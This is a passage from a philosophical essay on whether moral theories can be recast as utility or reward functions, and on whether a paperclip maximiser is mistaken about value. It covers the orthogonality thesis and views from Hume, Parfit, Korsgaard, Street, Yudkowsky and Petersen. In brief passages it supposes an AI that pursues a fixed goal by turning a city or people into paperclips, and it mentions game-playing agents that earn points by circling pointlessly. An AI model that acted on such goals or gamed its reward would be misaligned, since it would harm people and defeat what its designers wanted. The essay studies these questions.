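The function also has to change over time. Suppose that one lie today would save Ana from telling five lies of her own next week. If her ranking only favoured outcomes with fewer of her lies, she ought to lie today. Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the restated theory has to treat her lying now as far worse than her own future lies, and infinitely worse if the rule against lying is absolute.

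A commenter on the LessWrong post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* pointed out that the agent then needs a new utility function at almost every moment. Another commenter replied that the infinite penalty for past lies could stay in place, since nothing the agent does now can change them. Future lies are the difficulty, because if they carried the same infinite penalty today, the agent would have a reason to lie now to avoid them.

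The phrase "the lies I am telling now" stays the same, so the theory looks simpler than the rankings of outcomes it requires. A paperclip maximiser can use one ranking of possible histories for its whole existence, but Ana needs a series of them. Each gives no weight to lies that a later one ranks as the worst possible outcome.

### The claim that every plausible theory has an equivalent

Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis claims that for each plausible moral view there is a consequentialist view that gives the same verdict on every act. A more general version of the recipe supports this thesis. Portmore calls it the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. We take a theory's verdicts and rank the outcome of each permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives, without having to work out which features matter on the theory. If the theory also treats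 some acts as morally better than others, we copy that order too.

A function can match a moral theory as long as the theory's comparisons between acts form an order. Suppose that, on some theory, act A is morally better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No set of numbers can represent these comparisons, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

### Where the recipe fails

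Brown thinks that consequentialists should at least be able to explain what they mean by the slogan "maximise the good". On his definition, there has to be exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and in every choice the right acts are the ones whose outcomes come top. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Two agents with the same options get the same verdicts.
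- At least one option is always permissible.
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the right one is still available.

"Never lie" violates the condition about agents because it gives Ana and Ben different verdicts on the same pair of outcomes. Brown considers a reply that compares morality to a race. All the runners have the same goal, winning, even though one runner's winning is a different event from another's. Perhaps everyone likewise ought to maximise the same thing, the good relative to whoever is acting.

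Brown replies that this doesn't yield a single ranking. To get one, we would have to compare outcomes from Ana's position with outcomes from Ben's, and no choice that either of them faces depends on such a comparison. We could move all of Ben's outcomes up or down relative to Ana's without changing any verdict, so many rankings fit the theory equally well. The same problem arose in comparing two agents' utility functions, which have separate scales. Brown thinks people who hold agent-relative theories should say that there are many things to maximise, one for each of us, and no such thing as *the* good, but he does not conclude that these theories are incoherent.

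The condition about options rules out theories on which we only have to do well enough. Brown invents one on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the wellbeing that the best available act would produce. If the options would produce 100, 80 and 120 units of wellbeing, the threshold is 96, so the 100-unit option is permissible and the 80-unit option is not. If the third option would produce 60 units instead of 120, the threshold drops to 80 and both become permissible. The 100-unit option must rank above the 80-unit option in the first choice and tie with it in the second, so no fixed ranking gives both verdicts.

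Theories that permit self-sacrifice raise a similar problem. The Stanford entry describes someone with a severe headache and one aspirin left who meets a stranger with a mild headache. Taking the aspirin herself would relieve more pain, but most of us think she may also give it away. Theodore Sider's "self/other utilitarianism" allows both choices by using two rankings, one for the total good and one for the good of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

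Using two rankings makes the verdicts depend on what else is available. In Brown's example, world A is worth 1 to the agent and 1 to another person, world B is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the other person, and world C is worth 1 to the agent and 0 to the other person. If all three are available, the agent may choose A or B, but not C. If A is unavailable, she may choose either B or C.

The Stanford entry counts Sider's theory as a kind of consequentialism, but Brown says we cannot consequentialize it. They agree about its verdicts and disagree about how many rankings a consequentialist may use. Brown's stricter definition is the relevant one for deciding whether one function is enough.

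### Moral dilemmas

A moral dilemma, in Brown's sense, is a situation where every option is wrong. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who promised to call his wife at exactly 5pm, then forgot and promised to call a friend at the same time. Some people think David will do wrong whatever he does. But if he has finitely many options and each has a number, at least one has the highest number, so an instruction to maximise always permits something. Dreier is willing to dismiss as implausible theories that allow such dilemmas, while others have tried to accommodate them.

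Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below some alternative. This yields the right verdicts, but no objective function could represent the ranking, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle.

Another approach leaves some outcomes unranked. Suppose a man can call his wife or his friend, and neither call is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, both calls are wrong. Brown objects that an option is surely permissible if no alternative is better. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. If she later learns that Stonehenge is neither more nor less impressive, nor equally so, she has no grounds for complaint.

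Suikkanen objects that this approach creates dilemmas where there are none. Suppose we say that keeping promises and preventing harm are values that cannot be compared. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then tells you that she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain if you go. If the two values were incomparable, this would be a dilemma, but obviously you should stay at home. We could instead say that the values are incomparable only within a certain range, and adjust the range until it covers the cases that seem like dilemmas. Suikkanen accepts that this would match our judgements about the cases, but he doubts that we could justify that range except by saying that it produces the dilemmas we wanted.

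### When the agent's reasons matter

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that the recipe also fails for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, two of the main traditional rivals to consequentialism.

Hurley uses Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A just person would also pay. If we ask only which act was required, both did the right thing. But Aristotle distinguished doing what is just from doing it *justly*, which requires choosing the act for its own sake. Similarly, Kant held that a shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty is good for business acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Hurley reads both philosophers as assessing acts, not only the character of the people who perform them.

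If a consequentializer leaves the agent's reasons out of the outcomes she ranks, the just person and the gangster bring about the same kind of outcome, so her theory cannot reproduce the judgement that only one of them acted justly. If she includes the reasons, the best outcome is the one where someone does the right thing for the reasons Aristotle or Kant thought were right. Hurley says the verdicts now match only because she has copied the whole original theory into the ranking.

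Hurley uses a comparison with knowledge to answer the objection that a person's motives affect only how we judge the person, not the act. Two people may both believe something true, one because of good evidence and the other because of a mistake in reasoning. Only the first person's belief is knowledge, and most philosophers treat that as an assessment of the belief. Hurley acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether Kant took motives into account in assessing acts.

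Hurley's argument is less damaging if we only want a function that gives the right verdicts, since on his account we can get one by including people's reasons. He objects that the function adds nothing of its own.

### Agreement in verdicts and agreement in reasons

People can agree about which acts are right but disagree about why. The Stanford entry compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise happiness. Both approve of the same acts. If the believer became convinced that God wanted us to torture children, she would have to conclude that torturing them was right. The utilitarian would not, because her view doesn't depend on what God wants.

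The Footian Procedure is especially vulnerable here. If someone says Ana's lie is wrong because its outcome ranks low, we can ask why it ranks low. If the ranking came from the verdicts, the only answer is that the lie is wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a version of this objection in the early twentieth century, arguing that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong, and not the other way round.

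The procedure works equally well in other directions. We can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, and that it does so if and only if it maximises happiness. So the existence of a consequentialist version of a theory is not evidence that the original theory was consequentialist.

Consequentializers have replied in at least three ways, and Schroeder argues that two of these replies contradict each other.

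Dreier replies that only the verdicts of a moral view matter. On this account, a theory and its consequentialist equivalent are like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He imagines one person saying that equality helps to make acts right without being good, and another saying that equality is good and therefore helps to make acts right. He thinks they would soon realise that they were only using different words. Following Foot, he suspects that our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content to be distinct from the idea of what we should choose.

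Schroeder answers that many people have an idea of goodness with more content than that. He borrows an example from Robert Nozick, who considered a theory on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one individual's happiness against another's. The limit on what we may do to people only divides acts into those it allows and those it forbids. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a good reason to call happiness "good" and to describe the limit in other terms.

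If we combine the two parts into one ranking, we lose information that people may care about. Schroeder's example is a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong, even though it has a better result than leaving the children unvaccinated. In the combined ranking, her act comes below every permissible act. At best it comes just below them, next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity, which seem wrong in quite a different way.

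Portmore agrees that reasons matter, but he rejects the Footian Procedure for this purpose. He starts from judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, which he thinks we can make without first deciding which acts are right. For example, if a rescuer can save only one of two groups from drowning, I ought to prefer that he saves the group with my child in it, even if he ought to save the other group because it is larger. Portmore then adjusts judgements about preferences and judgements about acts until they fit together.

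This gives Portmore an answer about Ana. She has a special responsibility for what she does herself that she doesn't have for what her colleagues do, so she ought to prefer the outcome in which five of them lie. Her lie is then wrong because she ought to prefer the alternative, and the explanation isn't circular. But Portmore's method doesn't guarantee the same verdicts as the original theory. Suppose a theory requires a father to turn his daughter in to the police, and we are sure that he ought to prefer not to. Portmore would have to change one of these judgements, and he might reject the original theory's verdict.

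Christopher Howard objects that this still gives the wrong reason. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks killing the sixth person would be wrong because of that person's value, whereas Portmore's account seems to appeal to your self-indulgent preference for clean hands. The Stanford entry replies on Portmore's behalf that the preference can have a further source. Perhaps you owe the sixth person respect, so you ought to prefer not to use him as a means, and that makes it wrong to kill him.

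A Kantian might reply that the middle step adds nothing if respect for the sixth person already explains why killing him is wrong.

Dreier and Portmore cannot both be right. Portmore thinks a consequentialist version of a theory can be more attractive than the original, which is possible only if the two are different theories. According to Dreier, they are the same theory in different notation.

Other philosophers make a more modest claim. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory to use decision theory to work out what it implies under uncertainty, but he doesn't claim that the result explains why acts are right. Schroeder sees a risk even here, because the simplest function tends to become the default. Health economists, for example, often compare policies by adding up years of healthy life. They know how to adjust the total to reflect who gets those years but rarely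 do, even though many of them, and many of the officials who use their figures, think that distribution matters.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

A reward function is more limited than a function that scores whole outcomes, because it scores each action based only on the system's current state and the action itself. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that reward functions of this kind cannot express some tasks.

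A small example shows why. A delivery robot repeatedly travels round a building with two corridors, and in each corridor it keeps either left or right. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both. Suppose the robot gets *a* points for keeping left in the first corridor and *b* for keeping right, and *c* points for keeping left in the second corridor and *d* for keeping right. Its possible totals for one lap are:

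| Routine | Points per lap | Acceptable to the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | a + c | Yes |
| Right in both | b + d | Yes |
| Left, then right | a + d | No |
| Right, then left | b + c | No |

The combined score of the two acceptable routines is a + b + c + d, and so is that of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable routines scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the larger total, so no choice of points works. Engineers often give later rewards less weight, but this only multiplies each corridor's points by a fixed amount, so the same argument applies.

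The owner could still get a robot that behaves acceptably by rewarding it for keeping left in both corridors. But keeping right in both would then have the lowest score, even though she likes it just as much. The reward function would produce behaviour she accepts without representing what she wants.

She could also give the robot a memory. If its state includes the side it used in the first corridor, she can award a point whenever it uses the same side in the second. The cautious paperclip maximiser, whose utility is the square root of its number of paperclips, also needs a memory. Each paperclip has to earn fewer points than the one before, so the maximiser's state has to include how many it has already made. Both solutions resemble the step in Dreier's recipe that counts a lie as part of the outcome. What a reward function can express depends on what the designer includes in the state.

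### Right, good and fitting actions in reinforcement learning

If a reward function is to represent morality, we need to know which parts of a learning system correspond to ideas such as "right" and "good". In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask where four kinds of moral concept apply: what is right, what is good, what is *fitting* (a response that gets things right), and what is a *reason* for or against an act. For example, it is fitting to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, but not because most doctors have brown eyes.

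They apply these concepts to an action in a given state, to a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and to the reward signal itself. Their account comes to roughly this:

| | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting or unfitting | A reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a state | Right if it belongs to the best policy | Good if its reward is positive | Fitting if it belongs to the best policy | Does not apply |
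| Policy | Right if it earns the highest expected total | Better the more it earns | Fitting because it earns the highest expected total | Does not apply |
| Reward signal | Does not apply | Measures how good or bad the action is | Does not apply | Counts for or against the action |

An action with a negative reward can still be right if it leads to larger rewards later. Knoks and Slavkovik do not call the reward signal right or wrong, because it comes in degrees.

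Knoks and Slavkovik see a problem with both ways of interpreting the signal. We usually have several kinds of reasons for and against an act, such as a promise and a harm, but the signal is a single number. If we treat that number as a measure of goodness, an act can be good in only one respect. They contrast this with a choice between smoking a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and going for a run, which is healthy but uncomfortable. Suppose the cigarette gets 3 points for pleasure and loses 5 for health. The system receives −2, the same as it would for something mildly unpleasant with no effect on health. A designer could write a formula with separate terms for pleasure and health, and anyone who read it would see both, but the signal contains only their sum.

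Knoks and Slavkovik use this framework to assess earlier attempts to build moral agents. In 2016, Abel and two colleagues described a problem called "Cake or Death". An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion before acting. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask and then follow the answer. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong guess earns nothing, killing without asking has an expected score of 1.5, and baking without asking has an expected score of 0.5.

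Knoks and Slavkovik approve of one feature of this design, its "true ethical utility function", because it makes sense to call the agent's acts morally right or wrong relative to that function. But it follows that killing three people is the right act whenever the function scores it highest. Abel and his colleagues call the policy of asking "sensible" because it maximises expected reward, but Knoks and Slavkovik also object that this doesn't show the policy is moral.

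In the other study, Noothigattu and colleagues taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They trained one policy on the game's ordinary points, which include 200 for eating a "scared" ghost. They trained another on rewards inferred from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, which gave eating a ghost a weight of about −0.97. A third component selected which policy to follow at each moment. The program could do well in the game without eating ghosts, but Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral. The inferred rewards mix the game's goals, such as eating dots, with what the designers intended as moral penalties, so no part of the system represents morality separately.

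They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward function for each value, ranked in a fixed order of importance. An act can then be good in one respect and bad in another. But they still think the fixed order is too rigid. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

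### What a successful translation would establish

A hedonist's theory of value consists of a formula, "maximise total pleasure", and the claim that pleasure is what makes an outcome good. Some objective functions, like this one, can seem to include their own explanation because they name the thing that is supposed to make outcomes good. But a casino could use the same formula for its guests because happy guests spend more, and its managers need not believe the hedonist's claim.

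Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the question of why it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders from the question of why the answer counts as a reason. We can answer the first by saying that people are dying. A utilitarian would answer the second by appealing to consequences, and a Kantian by appealing to dignity. Either of them could write a function that scores donating above buying a plane ticket, and we could not tell from the scores who wrote it, so a function can record a theory of value without being one.

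## Whether a paperclip maximiser is mistaken about value

A paperclip maximiser might know more than any human about metallurgy, economics and even happiness, and still turn a city into paperclips. Philosophers disagree about whether the machine would be making a mistake, and those who think so disagree about what the mistake is. Many people's first reaction is that it has missed something, because the city was worth far more than the paperclips. If they are right, the machine's objective is rather like a false theory of value.

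### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so you can't infer a point's position along one from its position along the other.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A burglar who plans a flawless burglary is highly intelligent in this sense. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not how likely they are. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human values.

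Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal, which allows for exceptions. An agent that badly wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent, and an agent that needed twenty years to check its goal could hardly pursue it. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes such cases and defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. It is hard to deny this about making paperclips, because, as Armstrong argues, denying it about a particular goal means believing that a society determined to design an efficient machine with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources.

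Existing AI systems offer some support for the view that a capable system can have almost any goal. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that engineers can train a reinforcement learner to be excellent at maximising almost any reward function. Some systems trained on video games have found ways to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, which earns a high reward but is pointless by any human standard. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use rewards this varied to train a system that solves a broad range of real-world problems.

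*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis that intelligence is separate from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved animals to share certain values, but a weaker objection to the thesis. As Dung argues, an opponent has to show that some problem-solving abilities require *particular* final goals. A learner may need some goal to determine what is worth learning, but that goal could be making paperclips, which would give it reason to learn about steel.

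The orthogonality thesis is descriptive, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about value. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain it as the claim that an intelligent agent might pursue almost anything, and that "any goal is as good as any other". The second claim does not follow from the first. A printing press can reproduce true and false texts equally well, but that doesn't make the texts equally true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more careful version, in which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will aim at human welfare or "the objective moral good". This version leaves open the possibility that such a good exists and the system doesn't aim at it.

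Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might be superb at working out means to ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. If so, the maximiser would be intelligent in Bostrom's sense and badly mistaken about value.

### Hume and the limits of reason

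David Hume wrote in his *Treatise* (1739) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On his account, we can use reason to discover facts and work out what leads to what, but not to determine what to want in the first place. We can criticise a desire as unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't work. A paperclip maximiser could make both kinds of mistake. It might think a mountain contains iron when it doesn't, or build its factory on a flood plain. Once it had corrected all such mistakes, Hume's account would give us no grounds for calling its desire for paperclips unreasonable.

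Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out an argument, which he calls "Hume's dilemma", that a paperclip maximiser cannot learn that its final goal is wrong. Suppose the maximiser gives up paperclips for some other final goal. If it had a reason, it must have judged paperclips by some further standard, and meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary, and the machine has not learned anything.

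Goals that serve other goals do not raise this difficulty. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and learned to value its queen. It would still sacrifice the queen to win, because it learned what the queen was worth by the standard of winning.

People seem to learn new final goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company more than money, we think he has improved, not merely changed. Müller and Cannon argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it, and expect that a machine far exceeding humans in general intelligence could do the same. Dung replies that the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't provide a motive to change it, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would normally have no such motive.

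Hume thought that our judgements of virtue and vice come from sentiment, such as the disapproval we feel when we think about cruelty without regard to our own interests. He could therefore hold that some goals are worse than others, and call the maximiser's conduct monstrous, without accusing the maximiser of a mistake in reasoning.

Bostrom draws some support from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but his orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs alone can motivate, an intelligent agent might never form them, or might have a desire for paperclips strong enough to outweigh them.

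### Parfit and reasons that do not depend on desires

Parfit thought that some final goals are irrational even if they don't rest on a false belief. His example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this man was irrational, because the day a pain falls on doesn't affect how bad it is.

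On Parfit's view, the nature of agony gives us reasons to avoid and prevent it, whatever we want. So the maximiser ignores reasons it has, even if its means may suit its end perfectly. Bostrom does not dispute this. He says only that an agent who ignores such reasons could still have impeccable instrumental rationality, which is all he means by intelligence.

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is not enough to show that the maximiser is mistaken. The man cares about pain on other days, so his exception looks arbitrary even in light of his other concerns, whereas the maximiser does not care about pain at all. Parfit needs the stronger claim that pain gives a reason even to an agent with no concern for it, and someone could find the man irrational without accepting this claim.

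The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that the example shows even that much. Petersen retells her story of Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Street thinks Hortense seems to be in conflict with herself, and Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), agrees that such sudden changes of preference complicate Parfit's case. Street also imagines a creature whose psychology changes every Tuesday, so that he feels pain on that day but doesn't mind it. His indifference to future Tuesdays makes much more sense. Our verdict may depend on details that Parfit left out.

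If moral truths are objective, a superintelligence might discover them. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if they are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. But it also points out that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken, so a machine might know what it ought to do and still do something else.

Olle Häggström has described a way to close this gap. It combines three claims: there are objective moral truths (*moral realism*), a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of *moral internalism*). These seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. The claims are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About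 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent its opposite, externalism.

Dung replies that strong internalism is a view about when to *call* something a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound advice, yet be unmoved by any of it. A strong internalist will say that she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to keep her promises. She might, for example, be using "ought" only to report what other people think. The internalist doesn't deny that such a person could exist. Likewise, internalism allows for a machine that declares killing wrong while turning people into paperclips, but implies that its declaration isn't a genuine moral judgement.

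Externalists can say more simply that this machine knows the truth about value and does not care. It has no false belief about what is good, though Parfit thinks it ignores reasons that it has.

### Korsgaard and the commitments of an agent

Korsgaard, a Kantian, tries to find the maximiser's mistake in its own agency. A person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. If she acts on it, Korsgaard argues, she treats her own endorsement as enough to make the end worth pursuing. So she has to value her capacity to endorse ends, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are not private, so the person has to value the same capacity in others. If this is right, a machine that turns people into paperclips is inconsistent, because it relies on the worth of its own choices while giving no weight to theirs.

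The philosopher Allan Gibbard responded in 1999 by imagining a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and whose beliefs and aims fit together perfectly. It is hard to find a contradiction among them, and a machine with only one final goal seems even easier to make consistent.

David Enoch has a different objection to views that derive norms from the nature of agency. If you move a rook diagonally, you are no longer playing chess, but that is a criticism only if you had a reason to play chess rather than a similar game without that rule. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who lacks whatever Korsgaard thinks agents must have but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If we tell the shmagent that it doesn't qualify as an agent, it can reply that it never wanted to be one.

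One reply is that you can give up chess but not agency. Someone who asks why she should be an agent is already looking for a reason, which is something agents do. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), notes that some of Enoch's opponents think agency's norms have authority because we cannot escape agency. He argues that both sides have misidentified the source of that authority and have therefore overestimated Enoch's objection. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a mother has duties to her child even if she had no duty to become a mother.

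The comparison helps Korsgaard only if the maximiser is an agent in her demanding sense, which requires it to ask whether its impulses are reasons. Armstrong uses a much looser sense, in which something has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A machine could do that without reflecting on its reasons, and it would then be no more mistaken about value than a flood that destroys a city. If the machine does reflect on its reasons, Korsgaard's argument applies to it, but she still has to explain what is inconsistent about Caligula.

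### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula is possible, and that he would have good reason to torture people. On her view, *Humean constructivism*, an agent's reasons follow from the agent's own values together with the non-evaluative facts, and no truths about value hold independently of everyone's standpoint. Her other "ideally coherent eccentrics" include Rawls's man who counts blades of grass and someone who cares in the same way about clasping hands. A paperclip maximiser with consistent values would belong on the list.

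Street goes further than Hume, who denied only that reason could find fault with the machine's goal. According to Street, the machine really does have reasons to make paperclips. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) develops an account of "ought" for views like hers, on which agents' practical commitments make "ought" claims true. "The machine ought to build another factory" could then be true from the machine's standpoint, though this would not give anyone else a reason to help it. The machine could also be wrong about what it ought to do, for instance if it favoured one factory design without noticing that another would make more paperclips.

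Many people find it repugnant to say that Caligula has reason to torture anyone. Street replies that no actual human being is likely to meet her conditions, which require all of a person's beliefs and values to fit together perfectly. She adds that the conclusion seems less strange once we imagine such a creature in full detail, and that we would still have our own reasons to stop him. The first reply is less reassuring about machines, because an agent that cares about only one thing has far less to reconcile than people, who care about many things that conflict.

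One objection to views on which morality depends on our attitudes is that they cannot explain why morality seems objective. Jeroen Hopster (2017) replies that they can account for ordinary moral talk at least as well as realism can.

Street also argues that realists such as Parfit should be less confident than they are. Countless coherent sets of values are possible, and our history gave us ours. If the truth about value is independent of every standpoint, we should therefore expect to have missed it, as a person with one lottery ticket should expect to lose. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) rejects the comparison. We know that each lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how lotteries work. Street's argument depends on every possible system of values being about equally likely to be true, and a realist has no obvious reason to grant that. She may think it far more likely that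 suffering is bad than that only grass-counting matters. This reply won't persuade Street, because a grass-counter could defend his own starting point in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

Yudkowsky agrees with Street that a paperclip maximiser need not be making a mistake. But he disagrees that it ought to make paperclips, because he thinks "ought" refers to a standard that is independent of the machine.

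Yudkowsky's account uses the idea of *extrapolated volition*. Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, extends this reasoning to everything a person values. We can ask what she would want if she knew more facts, considered more arguments and understood herself better. Yudkowsky thinks that when she asks what is right, she is unknowingly asking what she would want under those conditions.

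The Arbital page compares rightness to counting. If there are six apples on a table, no apple is labelled "six", yet anyone who counts five is wrong. The number is the output of a function that takes the arrangement of the apples as input. Rightness might be the output of a vastly more complicated function, which would start from the things we now value, such as life, health and happiness, and also specify which arguments ought to change our minds.

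Yudkowsky argues that a pill that made you want to murder children would not make murder right, just as a pill that made you see seven apples would not add an apple to the table. The function depends on your mind as it actually is, so the person you would become after taking the pill would want something other than what is right. He thus avoids the conclusion that whatever people want is right for them.

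A paperclip maximiser could in principle work out our function without error. It could report that destroying a city is wrong, just as we can report that destroying the city would produce more paperclips. Making these reports need not change what either of us does. On Yudkowsky's view, then, we and the machine do not disagree about what is right. We have no argument that would persuade it to stop, but the validity of our arguments does not depend on whether they persuade it.

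Moore's "open question" argument is an obvious objection. It seems to make sense to ask whether what you would want after extrapolation is really good, but the question would be trivial if "good" just meant that. The Arbital page replies that two things can be identical without this being obvious, and that it may take a lot of thought to see it.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a more serious problem in a thought experiment they published in the early 1990s. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which the inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical composition. If one of them says "water isn't H₂O", she isn't contradicting chemists on Earth, because she is talking about a different liquid.

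On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise and blame each other and to decide how to act. But in the thought experiment, our use of "right" ultimately follows a consequentialist theory, while theirs follows a theory of strict duties, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. An Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", both could be correct. Horgan and Timmons think most of us would instead say that the two disagree about what is right.

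On the Arbital page, "right" refers, for each person at a given moment, to the result of extrapolating that person's wishes. If Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would still differ after learning every fact and hearing every argument, the word refers to one function on Earth and another on Twin Earth, and the two speakers are talking past each other. Similarly, a pacifist and a soldier on Earth whose extrapolated wishes diverged might argue for years about whether a war was right without discussing the same question. Horgan and Timmons later used the thought experiment against Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, which the Arbital page lists among the closest academic relatives of Yudkowsky's view.

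The maximiser Yudkowsky describes has no word for blaming others or justifying itself. It only predicts which actions lead to more paperclips, so it is easy to accept his verdict that it has no opinion about what is right. But we could imagine a society of maximisers who debate what they "ought" to do and feel something like guilt when they waste steel. If Horgan and Timmons are right about Twin Earth, that society probably does disagree with us about what is right. Yudkowsky's verdict would then hold for only some paperclip maximisers.

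C. L. Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude offers one defence of Yudkowsky. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if each knows exactly what both of them like. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings may seem to disagree because they cannot both have their way, but in that sense we also disagree with the paperclip maximiser about what should happen to the city. Janice Dowell questions whether the Twin Earth thought experiment is evidence at all, since competence in English gives us no special insight into what an imaginary population means by its words.

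Street faces a similar problem. If each "ought" depends on the speaker's standpoint, it is hard to explain how people with very different values could contradict one another. Parfit avoids this problem because he holds that everyone is trying to describe the same reasons.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen offers a reason to think that a paperclip maximiser might correct itself. He starts by noting that "maximise paperclips" is a vague instruction. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap at a touch? Are the things in the factory still paperclips if there is no paper left and nobody to use it? Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its goal for itself.

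Hume's dilemma seems to rule this out, since the machine would need a further goal to judge its answers by. Petersen replies that it could judge them by coherence, a standard too formal to count as a goal. It would adjust its beliefs and aims until they fitted together, treating none as fixed. For example, it could not both demand and forbid tiny paperclips, or aim to make paperclips from a material it knew did not exist. Scrooge may have worked out what he really wanted in a similar way. Petersen doesn't think coherence is enough to make an agent ethical, because he accepts that Gibbard's Caligula might be coherent. He thinks a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs about itself that, combined with coherence, would make it ethical.

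His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A coherent plan depends on the agent's later selves to carry it out, which is why Hortense's plans go so badly.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant that shared its goal. What matters is the thread of goals that connects them.
3. That thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine. To find out what its goal is, the machine should consider why they wanted paperclips. They wanted them for holding paper together, so it should make *useful* paperclips, which requires leaving some paper and some people.
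4. The designer might have been a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss at an office supply store. But other people shaped her goals too, and the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's.
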